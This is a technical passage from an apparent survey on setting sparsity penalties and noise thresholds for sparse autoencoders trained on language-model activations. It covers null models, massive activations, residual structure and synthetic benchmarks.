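The sample size is also sufficient but not necessary. The paper's survey of earlier results includes a method by Agarwal and colleagues that needs on the order of p² log p samples, or about 3 × 10⁹ here, but its guarantee covers only noiseless data. The theorem still holds with some outliers, meaning training vectors unrelated to the dictionary, as long as their total squared length is small enough.

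Even where the theorem applies, it shows only that a good local minimum exists. Training may end in a different one, and with enough atoms the global minimum may lie elsewhere. The theorem shows that a noise-based lower limit on λ makes sense for a learned dictionary, but it doesn't give the value of that limit for an SAE. According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), it is poorly understood whether the dictionaries that SAEs learn allow unique sparse codes, and the usual encoder is too simple to find those codes reliably.

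### Thresholds for matrices

The 31σ threshold applies to each token separately, but a real feature contributes to the activations of many tokens. One way to combine this evidence is to look for directions in which the activations vary more than they would from noise alone. Principal component analysis (PCA) does this by computing the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix. Each eigenvalue is the variance along its eigenvector.

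With limited data, even pure noise varies more in some directions than in others. For n noise vectors in d dimensions, the largest eigenvalue is close to

σ²(1 + √(d/n))²

when both n and d are large. With a million tokens and 768 dimensions, this is 1.056σ². Apart from a factor of √n, its square root is the QUT for matrices mentioned earlier.

If the data also has one signal direction, with variance v on top of the noise, the largest eigenvalue goes through an abrupt transition as v grows. The transition is named after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, who analysed the largest eigenvalue in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*. *Sparse PCA* (Feldman, Misiakiewicz and Romanov, 2024) states the result for real-valued data. If v is at most σ²√(d/n), the largest eigenvalue stays at the noise edge and, in the limit, the first eigenvector carries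 no information about the signal direction. Above that value, the eigenvalue separates from the noise and the eigenvector begins to line up with the signal direction.

A feature of strength a that is active on a small fraction q of tokens has a variance of about a²q. With d/n = 0.000768, PCA can detect it if a²q exceeds 0.028σ², so a feature of strength 5σ must be active on at least one token in 900. The formula in Feldman and colleagues' paper gives a cosine of 0.83 between the first eigenvector and the true direction if the feature is active on one token in 500, and 0.99 if it is active on one in 100. PCA can therefore find features well below 31σ if they are active often enough.

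Gavish and Donoho (2013), in *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)*, asked a different question. They wanted to remove noise from a matrix by setting its small singular values to zero, and looked for the cutoff with the lowest squared error. For a square n × n matrix, it is

(4/√3)√n σ ≈ 2.31√n σ

compared with a noise edge of 2√n σ. The cutoff is higher than the edge because a singular value just above it has very noisy directions, and keeping them adds more error than it removes. For large matrices of low rank, the rule does at least as well as being told the true rank and keeping that many singular values. If σ is unknown, 2.858 times the median singular value replaces the cutoff.

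The formula for other matrix shapes gives a cutoff of 1.42√n σ for a million tokens in 768 dimensions, compared with a noise edge of 1.03√n σ. This cutoff keeps a direction only if the signal variance along it is at least about as large as the noise variance. The best threshold for reconstruction is higher here than the one for selection, because this rule does not shrink the singular values it keeps. In the lasso example with 1,024 coefficients, it was lower.

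The table shows how often a single feature must be active to pass each criterion. The last row uses the earlier calculation at λ = 4.41σ.

| Criterion | Feature of strength 5σ | Feature of strength 10σ |
|---|---|---|
| Gavish and Donoho's cutoff | 1 token in 24 | 1 token in 99 |
| PCA's detection edge | 1 in 900 | 1 in 3,600 |
| An atom on the feature lowers the L1 loss more than memorising a token | 1 in 2,200 | 1 in 60,000 |

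Because the L1 loss uses sparsity, it can favour features that PCA cannot detect. A feature of strength 10σ that is active on one token in 10,000 adds only 0.01σ² to the variance, too little to distinguish from the noise. But in a million tokens, about 100 will have projections of about 10σ along the feature's direction, while the noise alone would rarely exceed 5σ. Training may not find this direction, even if including it in the dictionary would lower the loss.

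Matrix thresholds also cannot separate features that share a space. If two perpendicular features have equal variance, every pair of perpendicular directions in their plane explains the covariance equally well, so PCA may not recover the features themselves. The problem is worse when there are more features than dimensions, because a covariance matrix in 768 dimensions has only 768 eigenvalues. Suppose that 16,384 features point in random directions, and that 50 of them, each of strength 10σ, are active on an average token. The features then add between 4σ² and 10σ² of variance in every direction. All 768 eigenvalues exceed the edge for noise of level σ, but none corresponds to a single feature. If σ is unknown, one might mistake the whole spectrum for noise with a standard deviation of about 2.7σ.

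Feldman and colleagues show that other methods can find directions below PCA's edge if those directions have few nonzero coordinates. An SAE assumes a different kind of sparsity, in which few features are active on each token but each feature's direction may involve all 768 coordinates.

Matrix thresholds are therefore more useful for showing that activations contain some structure than for counting features or setting λ. A researcher could also use them to check whether an SAE's reconstruction error still contains directions that stand out from noise.

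### What theory says about recovery

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the best SAE generally fails to recover the true features unless they are extremely sparse. In one of its examples, three features point in directions 120° apart in a plane and have strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Projecting the activation onto each direction and applying a ReLU gives 0.3, 0 and 0, so two of the three features are lost.

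A better encoder would not recover the original strengths either. The three directions add up to zero, so strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 produce the same activation, and a sparse method would select them instead. This problem does not arise when only one feature is active at a time, which is the limit in which the theorem guarantees recovery.

The analysis leaves out the L1 penalty and the encoder bias, so it does not show whether a suitable threshold could help. It also assumes that no two features have a positive cosine. At most 2d directions in d dimensions can satisfy this, or 1,536 when d = 768, far fewer than 16,384. In simulations with 200 features in 20 dimensions, Cui and colleagues still found that each latent responded to fewer features as the features became sparser. This supports the general trend, but the theorem's condition is too restrictive to describe a typical SAE.

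Dorrell makes no assumption about how the data arose and asks which features an optimal dictionary can contain. One of the resulting conditions concerns pairs such as "dog" and "labrador", where the second feature is never active without the first. If the two atoms are distinct, the pair is unstable because changing the atoms can lower the loss. The usual results are splitting, where several narrow latents replace the broad one, and absorption, where the "dog" latent stays off for labradors. λ does not appear in this condition, so no noise threshold can make such a pair stable.

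λ does appear in Dorrell's condition on the residuals. A higher λ allows a dictionary to leave more structure unexplained. In the other direction, a wide enough dictionary will keep splitting features until it has one atom for each direction in which data points lie, apart from points within λ of the decoder's constant vector. In the extreme case, every activation gets its own atom. This matches the memorisation of noise described above, but it also happens to real features.

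Dorrell tested the condition on pairs of features in an SAE for GPT-2 small. On the kind of text used for training, none of the 14 million pairs among about 3,700 sufficiently active latents violated it, but some pairs did on French and German text and on computer code. The SAE thus behaves as an optimal dictionary should on text like its training data, which is evidence that training worked but not that the latents match the model's features.

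Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic. They assume that every activation is an exact combination of at most K true atoms, with no noise, and that small sets of atoms are far from linearly dependent. If the data include enough different combinations of atoms, any smaller dictionary that reproduces the activations exactly must use at least twice as many atoms for some activations. They also prove that a dictionary with too few atoms recovers the most common true atoms if its reconstruction error is close to the best possible. These are the atoms whose frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all the atoms that do not fit in the dictionary.

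The two papers study different problems, so this result need not contradict Dorrell's finding that wider dictionaries keep splitting. Dorrell's loss penalizes the sum of the coefficients, which favours combined atoms even if the separate ones are real, as in the earlier example of colours and shapes. Peng and colleagues limit the *number* of active atoms and do not penalize the size of their coefficients. They also exclude dictionaries with nearly parallel atoms, so similar activations cannot each have their own atom. Their results therefore favour fixing k, as a TopK SAE does, over choosing an L1 penalty. But they require k to be chosen appropriately, and the true K is unknown.

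To test the theory, they trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two text-embedding models. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE, with a cosine of at least 0.7. SAEs trained on different data shared 26% to 59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for PCA. Some broad features disappeared as the SAE grew, then came back at larger widths. They did not disappear when the smaller SAEs could use as many latents per text as the largest ones. This suggests that some splitting comes from too strict a sparsity setting.

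The matches are hard to explain as memorised noise, especially those between SAEs trained on different data. But they do not prove that the shared directions are the true atoms, since the same training method could produce the same combinations of features each time. Agreement is also much lower in some other comparisons between training runs.

### An SAE can reconstruct well without finding the features

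Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, tested recovery on noiseless synthetic data with 256 known features. The features pointed in random directions in 64 dimensions, and each was active on one token in 32, with a strength between 1 and 2. In some versions, up to half of the features could be active only together with a "parent" feature. The aim was to find out when an SAE recovers such pairs and when it merges them into one atom.

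Plascencia trained 200 ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, using 256 or 512 latents. None recovered all the features, and none contained a merged atom. A feature counted as recovered if it had its own atom with a cosine of at least 0.95, and only 0.42% of the features did. For a typical feature, the closest atom had a cosine between 0.47 and 0.73, depending on the settings, compared with about 0.34 for random atoms. Yet the SAEs reconstructed the signal almost perfectly, with an error of roughly 0.1% of the signal or less. They did this by activating a share of their latents 10 to 28 times as large as the share of features that were active. Plascencia calls this outcome the diffuse phase.

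Two checks make it unlikely that the SAEs failed to recover all the features because training stopped too early or used an unusual optimiser. Doubling the training time for one setting raised the typical cosine only from 0.727 to 0.729. Training with small random batches, as researchers usually do, gave almost the same result 64 times faster. Plascencia then used this faster method to train 20 SAEs at each of the 165 combinations of settings. None of these 3,300 SAEs recovered all the features either, although a third of them could not have done so with only 128 latents. The largest share of features matched at any setting was 4.6%.

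Because these data contain no noise, the universal threshold is zero. Plascencia used penalties close to zero, with λ between 0.0001 and 0.01, while the true coefficients were at least 1. Interference was far larger than any of these thresholds. With eight features active in 64 dimensions, their combined projection onto an absent feature's direction has a standard deviation of about 0.54. A penalty chosen from the noise alone would therefore leave the SAE in the diffuse phase.

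Treating the interference as noise would not solve the problem for a one-pass encoder that projects onto the atoms. The universal threshold for 256 atoms would then be 3.33 × 0.54 = 1.8, above 80% of the true coefficients. A penalty between 0.01 and 1 might still produce better atoms, but the experiment did not include that range. Among the values tested at one setting, λ = 0.003 gave the atoms closest to the true features, and those at 0.01 were further away. Increasing the number of latents from 256 to 512 helped more, raising the share of matched features from 0.1% to 3.6% at λ = 0.001.

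The data are harder than those in many toy experiments, with one active feature for every eight dimensions, compared with one for about every 15 in the earlier example of 50 active features in 768 dimensions. All the SAEs shared a single random set of true features, and Plascencia did not test TopK or JumpReLU SAEs. It is unclear whether the failure comes from the encoder, the loss or the path of training. Solving the lasso for each token, instead of using a one-pass encoder, would help distinguish these explanations.

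## Choosing the noise model for a network's activations

All the thresholds so far depend on σ, but a trained language model adds no noise to its activations. If it processes the same text twice, it computes the same numbers, apart from rounding. "Noise" therefore has to mean whatever part of an activation a researcher decides not to count as a feature. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the part that the features leave over as "unmodeled structure or noise", and a researcher cannot tell which from a single activation. Calculating QUT therefore requires choosing a null model, and this choice affects both λ and what it means for a latent to pass.

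### Four candidates

| Null model | How to simulate one vector | What a projection above the threshold suggests |
|---|---|---|
| White Gaussian noise | Draw d independent Gaussian values with standard deviation σ | Any structure, including plain correlation |
| Gaussian with the activations' covariance Σ | Factor Σ as LLᵀ and multiply L by d independent standard Gaussian values | Structure beyond the mean and covariance, such as sparsity |
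| Shuffled coordinates | Take each coordinate's value from a different, randomly chosen token | Coordinates that depend on one another, including plain correlation |
| The SAE's residual | Draw x − x̂ from a random held-out token | Something larger than what the SAE usually misses |

In each case one subtracts the mean activation first, then finds the largest projection onto any atom and repeats, as in the earlier recipe.

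White noise is the simplest model, but activations can fail to match it for reasons unrelated to sparse features. If the variance along one atom is ten times the average, the projection onto that atom exceeds 4.41σ on 8% of tokens even if the data are Gaussian.

Shuffling each coordinate across tokens keeps its exact distribution, including any extreme values, but destroys the features. A feature of strength 10σ that is spread evenly over 768 coordinates shifts each of them by only 0.36σ. These shifts add up to 10σ along the feature's direction in a real activation, but shuffling scatters them across different tokens. Shuffling also removes ordinary correlations between coordinates, so this null has the same weakness as white noise. Rotating the activations to their principal components before shuffling avoids this problem, because the components are uncorrelated and shuffling them leaves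 the covariance unchanged.

Using the residual as a direct measurement of noise is circular. Whenever the lasso turns on a latent, the residual's largest projection is exactly λ, so QUT returns the λ the researcher started with. This is only roughly true for a one-pass encoder, but the problem is similar. The residual is more useful for estimating a variance or covariance, from which one can simulate fresh Gaussian noise.

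A network with random weights could also serve as a null model, but it tests whether training created the structure, which is a different question.

### Why a Gaussian with the same covariance is the natural null

An SAE is meant to find directions that are inactive on most tokens and strongly active on a few, but a Gaussian has no such directions. If we rescale its principal components to equal variance, its density depends only on a vector's length, so rotating the data doesn't change its distribution. No set of atoms can then give sparser codes than a rotated copy of the same set. Before rescaling, some directions have more variance than others, but the covariance already describes these differences.

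Suppose a feature has strength 10 and is active on 1% of tokens, with noise of standard deviation 1. The projection onto its direction has a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 1.99. It exceeds 7 on about one token in 100. A Gaussian with the same mean and variance exceeds 7 on one token in two million. The covariance-matched null is therefore good at detecting rare, strong features. (Knockoffs, which are synthetic copies of variables that preserve their covariance, rely on a similar idea to test variables one at a time.)

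This null is bad at detecting common features. If a feature is active with strength a on half of all tokens, its standard deviation is a/2, so its projection when active is only one standard deviation above the mean. Making the feature stronger doesn't help, because the null's variance grows with it. With 16,384 atoms and a threshold of 4.41 standard deviations, a feature of constant strength can pass only if it is active on fewer than about one token in 20, even without any other noise.

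In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied latents that fire on a large share of tokens, including some that track a token's position or part of speech. They conclude that dense latents have functional roles and are not just training noise. A latent that fails this test may therefore be a real feature that isn't sparse.

The larger problem is that the covariance includes the variance of the features themselves. In the earlier example with 50 active features of strength 10σ, the matched Gaussian includes their interference, which raises the universal threshold from 4.41σ to 12.1σ, above the features' strength. This threshold is at least realistic for a one-pass encoder, whose projections contain the interference, but it is much too high for the lasso, which removes most of it.

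### When one direction has most of the variance

Under the covariance-matched null, the noise level differs between atoms. For atom u_j, it is

σ_j = √(u_jᵀΣu_j)

and the universal threshold becomes σ_j√(2 log p). In a JumpReLU SAE, these could be the starting cutoffs. With an L1 penalty, one can multiply each coefficient by σ_j in the penalty and set λ = 2√(2 log p) for the usual squared-error loss. Giacobino and colleagues give the corresponding zero-thresholding function for a lasso with unequal weights, which is the largest *weighted* projection. During training the atoms move, so the σ_j have to be updated. They should also be treated as constants when computing gradients, since otherwise training could lower the penalty by turning atoms towards directions with little variance.

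A single σ can be very wrong. Suppose one axis has 99.9% of the total variance V, and the other 767 directions share the rest equally. A single σ, calculated from the average variance, is √(V/768). The true noise level perpendicular to the axis is √(0.001V/767), so the single σ is too high by a factor of

√(1000 × 767/768) ≈ 32

A threshold of 4.41σ would then be about 139 times the noise level in those directions, and would remove almost everything.

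Using a separate noise level for each atom doesn't fully solve this. An atom with a cosine of 0.0011 to the dominant axis gets as much variance from that axis as from all the other directions combined. A random atom typically has a cosine of 0.036, so it gets about 1,000 times as much variance from the dominant axis as from the other directions, and its σ_j is nearly the same as the single σ. Removing the dominant axis before estimating the noise is better.

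Real models come close to this case. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) studied massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few token positions. These values caused the first principal component (PC1) to have between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models. The table shows six of these models, and its third column applies the calculation above to each. The last two columns give the share of an SAE's 50 most important features that recurred in another training run. A feature's importance is how much the model's loss rises when the feature is set to zero.

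| Model | PC1's share of variance | Factor by which a single σ is too high | Top 50 shared, TopK | Top 50 shared, ReLU with L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 32 | 6% | 97% |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 5.8 | 5.5% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% | 5.7 | 56% | 97% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.4% | 5.3 | 10% | 98.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78.1% | 2.1 | 80.5% | 97% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0% | 1.8 | 90% | 95% |

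In the five worst-affected models, only 5% to 11% of the 50 most important TopK features recurred across runs, compared with 47% to 63% of all features. This happens because many sets of atoms can reconstruct PC1. One atom can point straight along it, or several can each point partly along it while their other components cancel. TopK training doesn't favor the single atom, so each run finds a different set. Removing one atom from the set breaks the cancellation, which makes that atom look very important.

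An L1 penalty is larger for the partly aligned atoms than for a single aligned atom. If each has a cosine of 0.1 to PC1, their coefficients must add up to ten times that of the single aligned atom. When Delisle and Tan added an L1 penalty to a TopK SAE for GPT-2, sharing among the top 50 features rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and reconstruction changed by less than 1%. This supports keeping some penalty on the size of coefficients, even if k already fixes their number.

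Massive activations also distort reconstruction scores. The SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. Someone who took the unexplained 0.04% as the noise share would conclude that the activations were almost free of noise. For the released Gemma Scope 2 SAEs, the unexplained share was typically 2.1 times as high outside PC1 as overall, and for Qwen-Scope it was 98.8 times as high. The Qwen-Scope figure is somewhat unfair, because the Qwen Team removed activations of extreme length before training. After Delisle and Tan removed about 0.8% of activations in the same way, the ratio fell to about 1.03.

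The fix is to subtract the PC1 component, train the SAE on what remains, and add the component back to the reconstruction. With this change, the share of the top 50 features that recurred in the affected models rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%, and the reconstruction error outside PC1 fell by 0.8–33.9%. Still, only 44–68% of all features recurred, so the fix did not make SAEs reproducible in general.

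Removing PC1 would also keep it from setting σ for a noise threshold. Dropping the first token of each text is sometimes enough. This cut PC1's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Another option is whitening, which rescales every principal component to about the same variance so that one σ fits all directions. On Qwen-2.5-7B, whitening reduced the error outside PC1 by 39.4%, slightly more than removing PC1 did, but it increased the total error to 2.4 times that of the standard SAE.

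### Correlated atoms

Overlap between atoms makes the projections onto them correlated, but unequal variances can also correlate the projections onto perpendicular atoms. For example, if one axis has a variance of 99 and another a variance of 1, the projections onto two perpendicular atoms at 45 degrees to both axes have a correlation of 0.98.

For Gaussian noise, the formula sets the threshold higher than necessary when the projections are correlated. By Šidák's inequality (1967), the probability that all p projections stay within ± their thresholds is at least the product of the individual probabilities, whatever their correlations, so independence is the worst case. The inequality also holds when each atom has its own σ_j.

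Šidák's inequality does not apply to SAEs, because only large *positive* projections matter there. Negative correlations can therefore make false selections slightly more likely than they would be under independence. For 16,384 atoms, the chance is 8.3% if the projections are independent, and it cannot exceed the 8.6% limit calculated earlier. Simulating with the actual dictionary avoids both errors.

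### Heavy tails

Šidák's inequality requires Gaussian noise. If the noise produces extreme values more often, the formula can fail badly. Take the Laplace distribution, whose tails fall off exponentially. With standard deviation σ, a value exceeds t in size with probability e^(−√2 t/σ). The largest of p values is therefore about

σ log p / √2

For p = 131,072, the threshold is 8.3σ for Laplace noise, compared with 4.9σ for Gaussian noise. At the Gaussian threshold, Laplace noise would turn on about 68 latents per token, compared with 0.08 for Gaussian noise. Some SAEs have only that many latents active in total. Keeping the chance of any false latent at 5% under Laplace noise would require a threshold of 9.9σ.

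A projection adds up many coordinates, and sums of many independent values are close to Gaussian. If all 768 coordinates are independent Laplace values with equal variance, projections onto an atom in a random direction exceed 4.9σ only about 30% more often than they would under a Gaussian. This raises false latents from 0.08 to about 0.10 per token.

This averaging fails if a few coordinates have most of the variance, as with massive activations, or if the atom depends on just a few coordinates. It also fails if all the coordinates become large on the same tokens. For example, if the noise on each token is Gaussian but its variance follows an exponential distribution across tokens, every projection has exactly a Laplace distribution, no matter how many coordinates it combines. The false latents are concentrated on the noisiest tokens, so the 5% threshold is about 7.7σ rather than 9.9σ. Rescaling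 each activation to the same length, as Gao and colleagues do, would largely remove this problem. The square-root lasso would have a similar effect, because it compares each projection with the length of the activation.

Sparse features also produce heavy tails. A null model that matches the tails along every atom would therefore treat real features as noise and set the threshold too high to find them. If the noise itself is heavy-tailed, a Gaussian null would set the threshold too low and treat some noise as features. The distribution along one atom is not enough to tell whether its heavy tails come from a feature or from noise, but if random directions have tails as heavy as those of the learned atoms, that is a reason to suspect noise.

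### Dependent tokens

Tokens in the same document share a topic, a language and a style, so their activations are not independent. This makes estimates of σ and of firing rates less certain than they would be with the same number of independent tokens. If every document has 1,000 tokens and the quantity being averaged has a correlation of 0.05 between tokens of the same document, a million tokens give an estimate only about as precise as 20,000 independent tokens would. The dependence doesn't change the average number of false latents per token, which depends only on the distribution of single activations.

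The usual solution is to repeatedly draw whole documents with replacement, keep all their tokens, and recalculate the estimate to see how much it varies. Delisle and Tan did this with 75 articles and 1,000 repetitions to get confidence intervals for their sharing rates. Giacobino and colleagues' method of resampling single rows would be misleading here because it treats every row as independent.

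Dependence also matters when the atoms are learned. In the earlier calculation, once a direction of strength 10σ had appeared about 17 times, an atom for that direction was more useful than one that memorised a token. A component shared by all the tokens of a single document could appear that often within a paragraph, and the resulting atom might describe only that document. Detecting this requires held-out text from documents that were not used in training.

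### What SAEs leave unexplained

If an SAE found all the features, its residual would be the noise. Gao and colleagues found that reconstruction error levels off above zero as SAEs grow, and suggested that the remaining error might come from denser structure in the activations, such as Gaussian noise. Later studies found that much of the residual does not look like noise.

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tried to predict the residuals of 329 SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models from the original activations. They fitted linear regressions on 150,000 tokens and tested them on another 97,000. The regressions explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the residual vector and usually 70% to 95% in its squared length.

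The result for the residual's length is the stronger evidence against simple noise. Noise is part of the activation, so a regression on the activation can predict some of it even if it is random, especially in directions where the features have little variance. But if the noise were Gaussian and independent of the features, its squared length would be uncorrelated with the activation, and the regression would explain almost none of the variation in squared length. The residual's length must therefore depend on the content of the token. The activation's length was a much worse predictor than the full activation, so this dependence isn't only due to long activations having large residuals.

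The researchers then separated the residual into a part the regression could predict and a part it could not. In the middle layers, the unpredictable part stayed about the same size as SAEs became wider at a fixed L0, while the predictable part shrank. They think the predictable part contains features the SAE has not learned yet. An SAE trained on the unpredictable part left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the predictable part, and its latents were harder to interpret. Finding better coefficients for the same dictionary hardly reduced the unpredictable part.

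The predictable and unpredictable parts of the residual both affected the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size, so even the unpredictable part is not harmless noise. But if half of the residual's variance is missed features, a σ estimated from the whole residual is about 1.4 times too high.

How much structure remains in the residual depends on the SAE's training text. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared SAEs trained on clinical text with the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs for the same model, Gemma 2 9B. The specialised SAEs left a smaller residual that was also harder to predict from the activation. This supports the idea that the predictable part contains features that a larger or more specialised dictionary could learn. It also means that an estimate of σ from the residual depends partly on the SAE.

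Residuals also contain information about specific tasks. In *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a preliminary study of Gemma 2 2B, the model had to choose between singular and plural verbs. Replacing the residual with one from a sentence whose subject had the opposite grammatical number pushed the model towards the wrong verb. Random noise would be unlikely to do this.

Replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction changes a model's predictions much more than moving the activation the same distance in a random direction, which some researchers called pathological. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, reproduced this result with about 2 million tokens. They then replaced the random directions with differences between pairs of Gaussian vectors with the same covariance as real activations. These changed the predictions about as much as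 the SAE errors did, although the match varied between layers.

White noise was the wrong comparison because most of its length lies in directions that the activations rarely use. Differences between two real activations had almost the same effect as differences between two Gaussian vectors with matched covariance, so the covariance accounted for most of the gap between white noise and real activations. This supports matching the covariance, but the test measured sensitivity, not sparsity.

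*ScopeSAE* (2026), which proposes a method for finding features across a whole model, reports a contrasting result. The SAE's residual was nearly perpendicular to the gradient of the model's prediction, with an average absolute cosine of 0.01. The model predicted text better from the reconstruction than from the original activation, and adding the perpendicular part of the residual back raised the loss by 0.33. The SAE seems to have removed something that hurt prediction in that setting. But the perpendicular part still affects the model, since adding it back changes the loss this much, even if a small step along it would not.

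Realistic activations are also difficult to simulate by adding features to noise. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built artificial activations from SAE latents and matched some of the latents' statistical and geometric properties. Small changes to a real activation barely affect GPT-2's output, but the artificial activations lacked this stability. A threshold that works on simulated mixtures may therefore behave differently on real activations.

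### Estimating the noise level

The median absolute deviation is more useful than the standard deviation for separating noise from sparse features. For each atom, it is the median distance of many tokens' projections from their own median. Dividing it by 0.6745 gives the standard deviation for Gaussian data. In the earlier example of a feature with strength 10 on 1% of tokens, where the true noise level is 1, the standard deviation is 1.41 and this estimate is 1.01. The estimate still includes interference, because many features each add a little of it on almost every token.

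The residual needs a correction because the active latents fit some of the noise. An estimator that Giacobino and colleagues describe divides the squared residual by the number of observations minus the number of selected variables. For an SAE this would be

σ² = ‖x − x̂‖² / (d − L0)

With 50 active latents in 768 dimensions, the correction raises σ by only 3%. It fails for the protein SAEs described earlier, where L0 exceeded d at two layers and the formula would give a negative variance.

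The value of λ depends heavily on how the noise is estimated. For 131,072 atoms, the earlier calculation from Anthropic's unexplained variance gave a λ between 2.5 and 3.9. Using the full variance of the activations instead, and assuming that it is equal in all directions, gives λ = 9.7. Anthropic's default of 5 lies between these estimates, which is reassuring, but the range is too wide to determine whether 4 or 8 would be better.

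### The slope heuristic

A different approach finds the penalty from the data without simulating any noise. *Minimal penalties and the slope heuristics* explains it for least-squares regression with n observations, where one has to choose among models of increasing dimension D. The method minimises

(squared error)/n + C·D/n

Once a model contains all the signal, each extra dimension only fits noise. This lowers the expected squared error by σ², while the penalty adds C. If C is below σ², adding dimensions always pays, so the method picks one of the largest models. If C is above σ², it stops near the point where the signal ends. The chosen dimension therefore drops sharply as C passes σ², which is called the minimal penalty. The best penalty for prediction is twice as large, 2σ². In practice:

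1. Find the best model for each of many values of C.
2. Look for the value at which the chosen dimension drops most sharply. This is also an estimate of σ².
3. Double that value and use the model it selects.

The method still assumes independent noise with equal variance, but it doesn't require knowing the variance in advance. It also can't be applied directly to an SAE, because an SAE can select any subset of its atoms instead of adding them in a fixed order. The SAE selects the atoms that happen to fit the noise best, and each of these lowers the error by much more than σ². With a penalty of 2σ² per atom, the same as AIC's, noise alone would turn on about 1,300 of 16,384 latents.

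One could still lower the penalty and watch for a sharp rise in L0. The table shows what would happen with a fixed dictionary of 16,384 atoms, 50 strong features, Gaussian noise and no interference.

| Threshold | Latents turned on by noise | L0 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.41σ | 0.1 | 50 |
| 4σ | 0.5 | 51 |
| 3.5σ | 4 | 54 |
| 3σ | 22 | 72 |
| 2.5σ | 102 | 152 |
| 2σ | 373 | 423 |

L0 bends upwards around 3σ but does not jump. With a penalty on the number of active latents, doubling λ multiplies the threshold by √2, which raises it from 3σ to 4.2σ, close to the universal threshold. But placing the bend at 2.5σ would give a threshold of 3.5σ and about three false latents per token, while placing it at 3.5σ would give 4.9σ and almost none. The factor of two also comes from theory about prediction with ordered models, and the survey lists both large collections of models and identifying the true model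 as open problems.

For SAEs, the bend in L0 as the threshold falls would reflect whatever disturbs the projections, including interference, so a researcher would not have to model it. With a fixed dictionary, the test only requires encoding the same tokens at several thresholds. The test depends on a gap between the weakest features and the noise. If feature strengths continue smoothly down to the noise level, L0 will rise gradually and there may be no bend.

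## Which penalties recover known features in synthetic data

With synthetic data, researchers can apply the generative standard directly. They choose a set of directions, add up a few of them to make each activation, train an SAE on the result and compare its atoms with the chosen directions.

The experiments described here either fix L0 or adjust λ until L0 reaches a target. None sets λ from a noise threshold, but their data are enough to calculate where such a threshold would fall and to see what SAEs learn above and below it.

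### A benchmark with 16,384 known features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a standard data set for such tests in *SynthSAEBench*. SynthSAEBench-16k has 16,384 features, which point in nearly random directions in 768 dimensions. On average, 34 are active at once, with mean strengths between 4 and 5. The most common feature is active on up to 40% of samples, and the rarest on about one in 2,000. Each activation is the sum of its active features plus a small constant vector, with no added noise.

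About two thirds of the features form trees, like "animal", "dog" and "golden retriever", where a feature can be active only if its parent is. At most one child of each parent is active at a time. The features also have weak random correlations with each other.

The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents, because a language model probably has more features than any SAE has latents. Two scores measure how well it does:

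- The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each atom with a different true feature and averages the cosines. It measures whether the directions are right.
- F1 treats each latent as a detector for its closest feature. It combines precision (how often the feature is present when the latent fires) with recall (how often the latent fires when the feature is present).

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five kinds of SAE at L0 values from 15 to 45. Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1 but reconstructed the activations poorly. In a Matryoshka SAE, the first 128 latents have to reconstruct the activation on their own, as do the first 512 and the first 2,048, which pushes general features into the early latents. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which pick one latent at a time and subtract its contribution before picking the next, had the best reconstruction but poor MCC and F1. JumpReLU and BatchTopK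 SAEs scored similarly on all three measures.

No SAE had an F1 much above 0.88. Logistic regression trained with the true labels reached 0.974 on the same activations, so a linear readout can recover information that the SAEs miss.

A higher L0 raised recall and lowered precision, so F1 peaks at an intermediate L0. The researchers describe an L0 of 25 as a good setting for most of the SAEs. This is below the true L0 of 34, as expected when three quarters of the features have no latent of their own.

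The best L0 also depends on which score is used. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 more SAEs on these data and got MCC values between 0.56 and 0.79. For most designs, F1 fell once L0 rose above its best value, but MCC stayed high. A penalty that is too low therefore harms the selection of active latents more than it harms the atoms.

For the L1 and JumpReLU SAEs, an automatic controller adjusted λ during training until L0 reached its target. The benchmark therefore compares designs at the same L0 and does not test any rule for choosing λ.

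### Treating interference as noise

Because these data contain no noise, any useful threshold has to come from interference.

The calculation is the same as in the earlier example with 50 active features. If 34 features are active, each with strength 4.5, their combined projection onto an absent feature's direction has a standard deviation of

4.5 × √(34/768) = 0.95

The universal threshold for 16,384 atoms is then 4.41 × 0.95 = 4.2, about the same as the strength of the features. For an SAE with 4,096 latents it is 3.9.

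The lengths of the benchmark's activations provide a check. They average 28 with a standard deviation of 5, so the average squared length is 28² + 5² = 809, or 1.05 per dimension. This gives an interference level of 1.03 and a threshold of 4.5. The figure is a little higher partly because the common features have strengths closer to 5.

Both calculations assume that the active features are unrelated to the absent one, which is not quite true in this data set, where a feature's largest cosine with any other feature averages about 0.15. If a parent and child overlap that much, the parent adds 0.75 to the child's projection whenever the parent is active without that child. Because this interference is the same each time, a threshold based on the average size of the interference is too low for that child.

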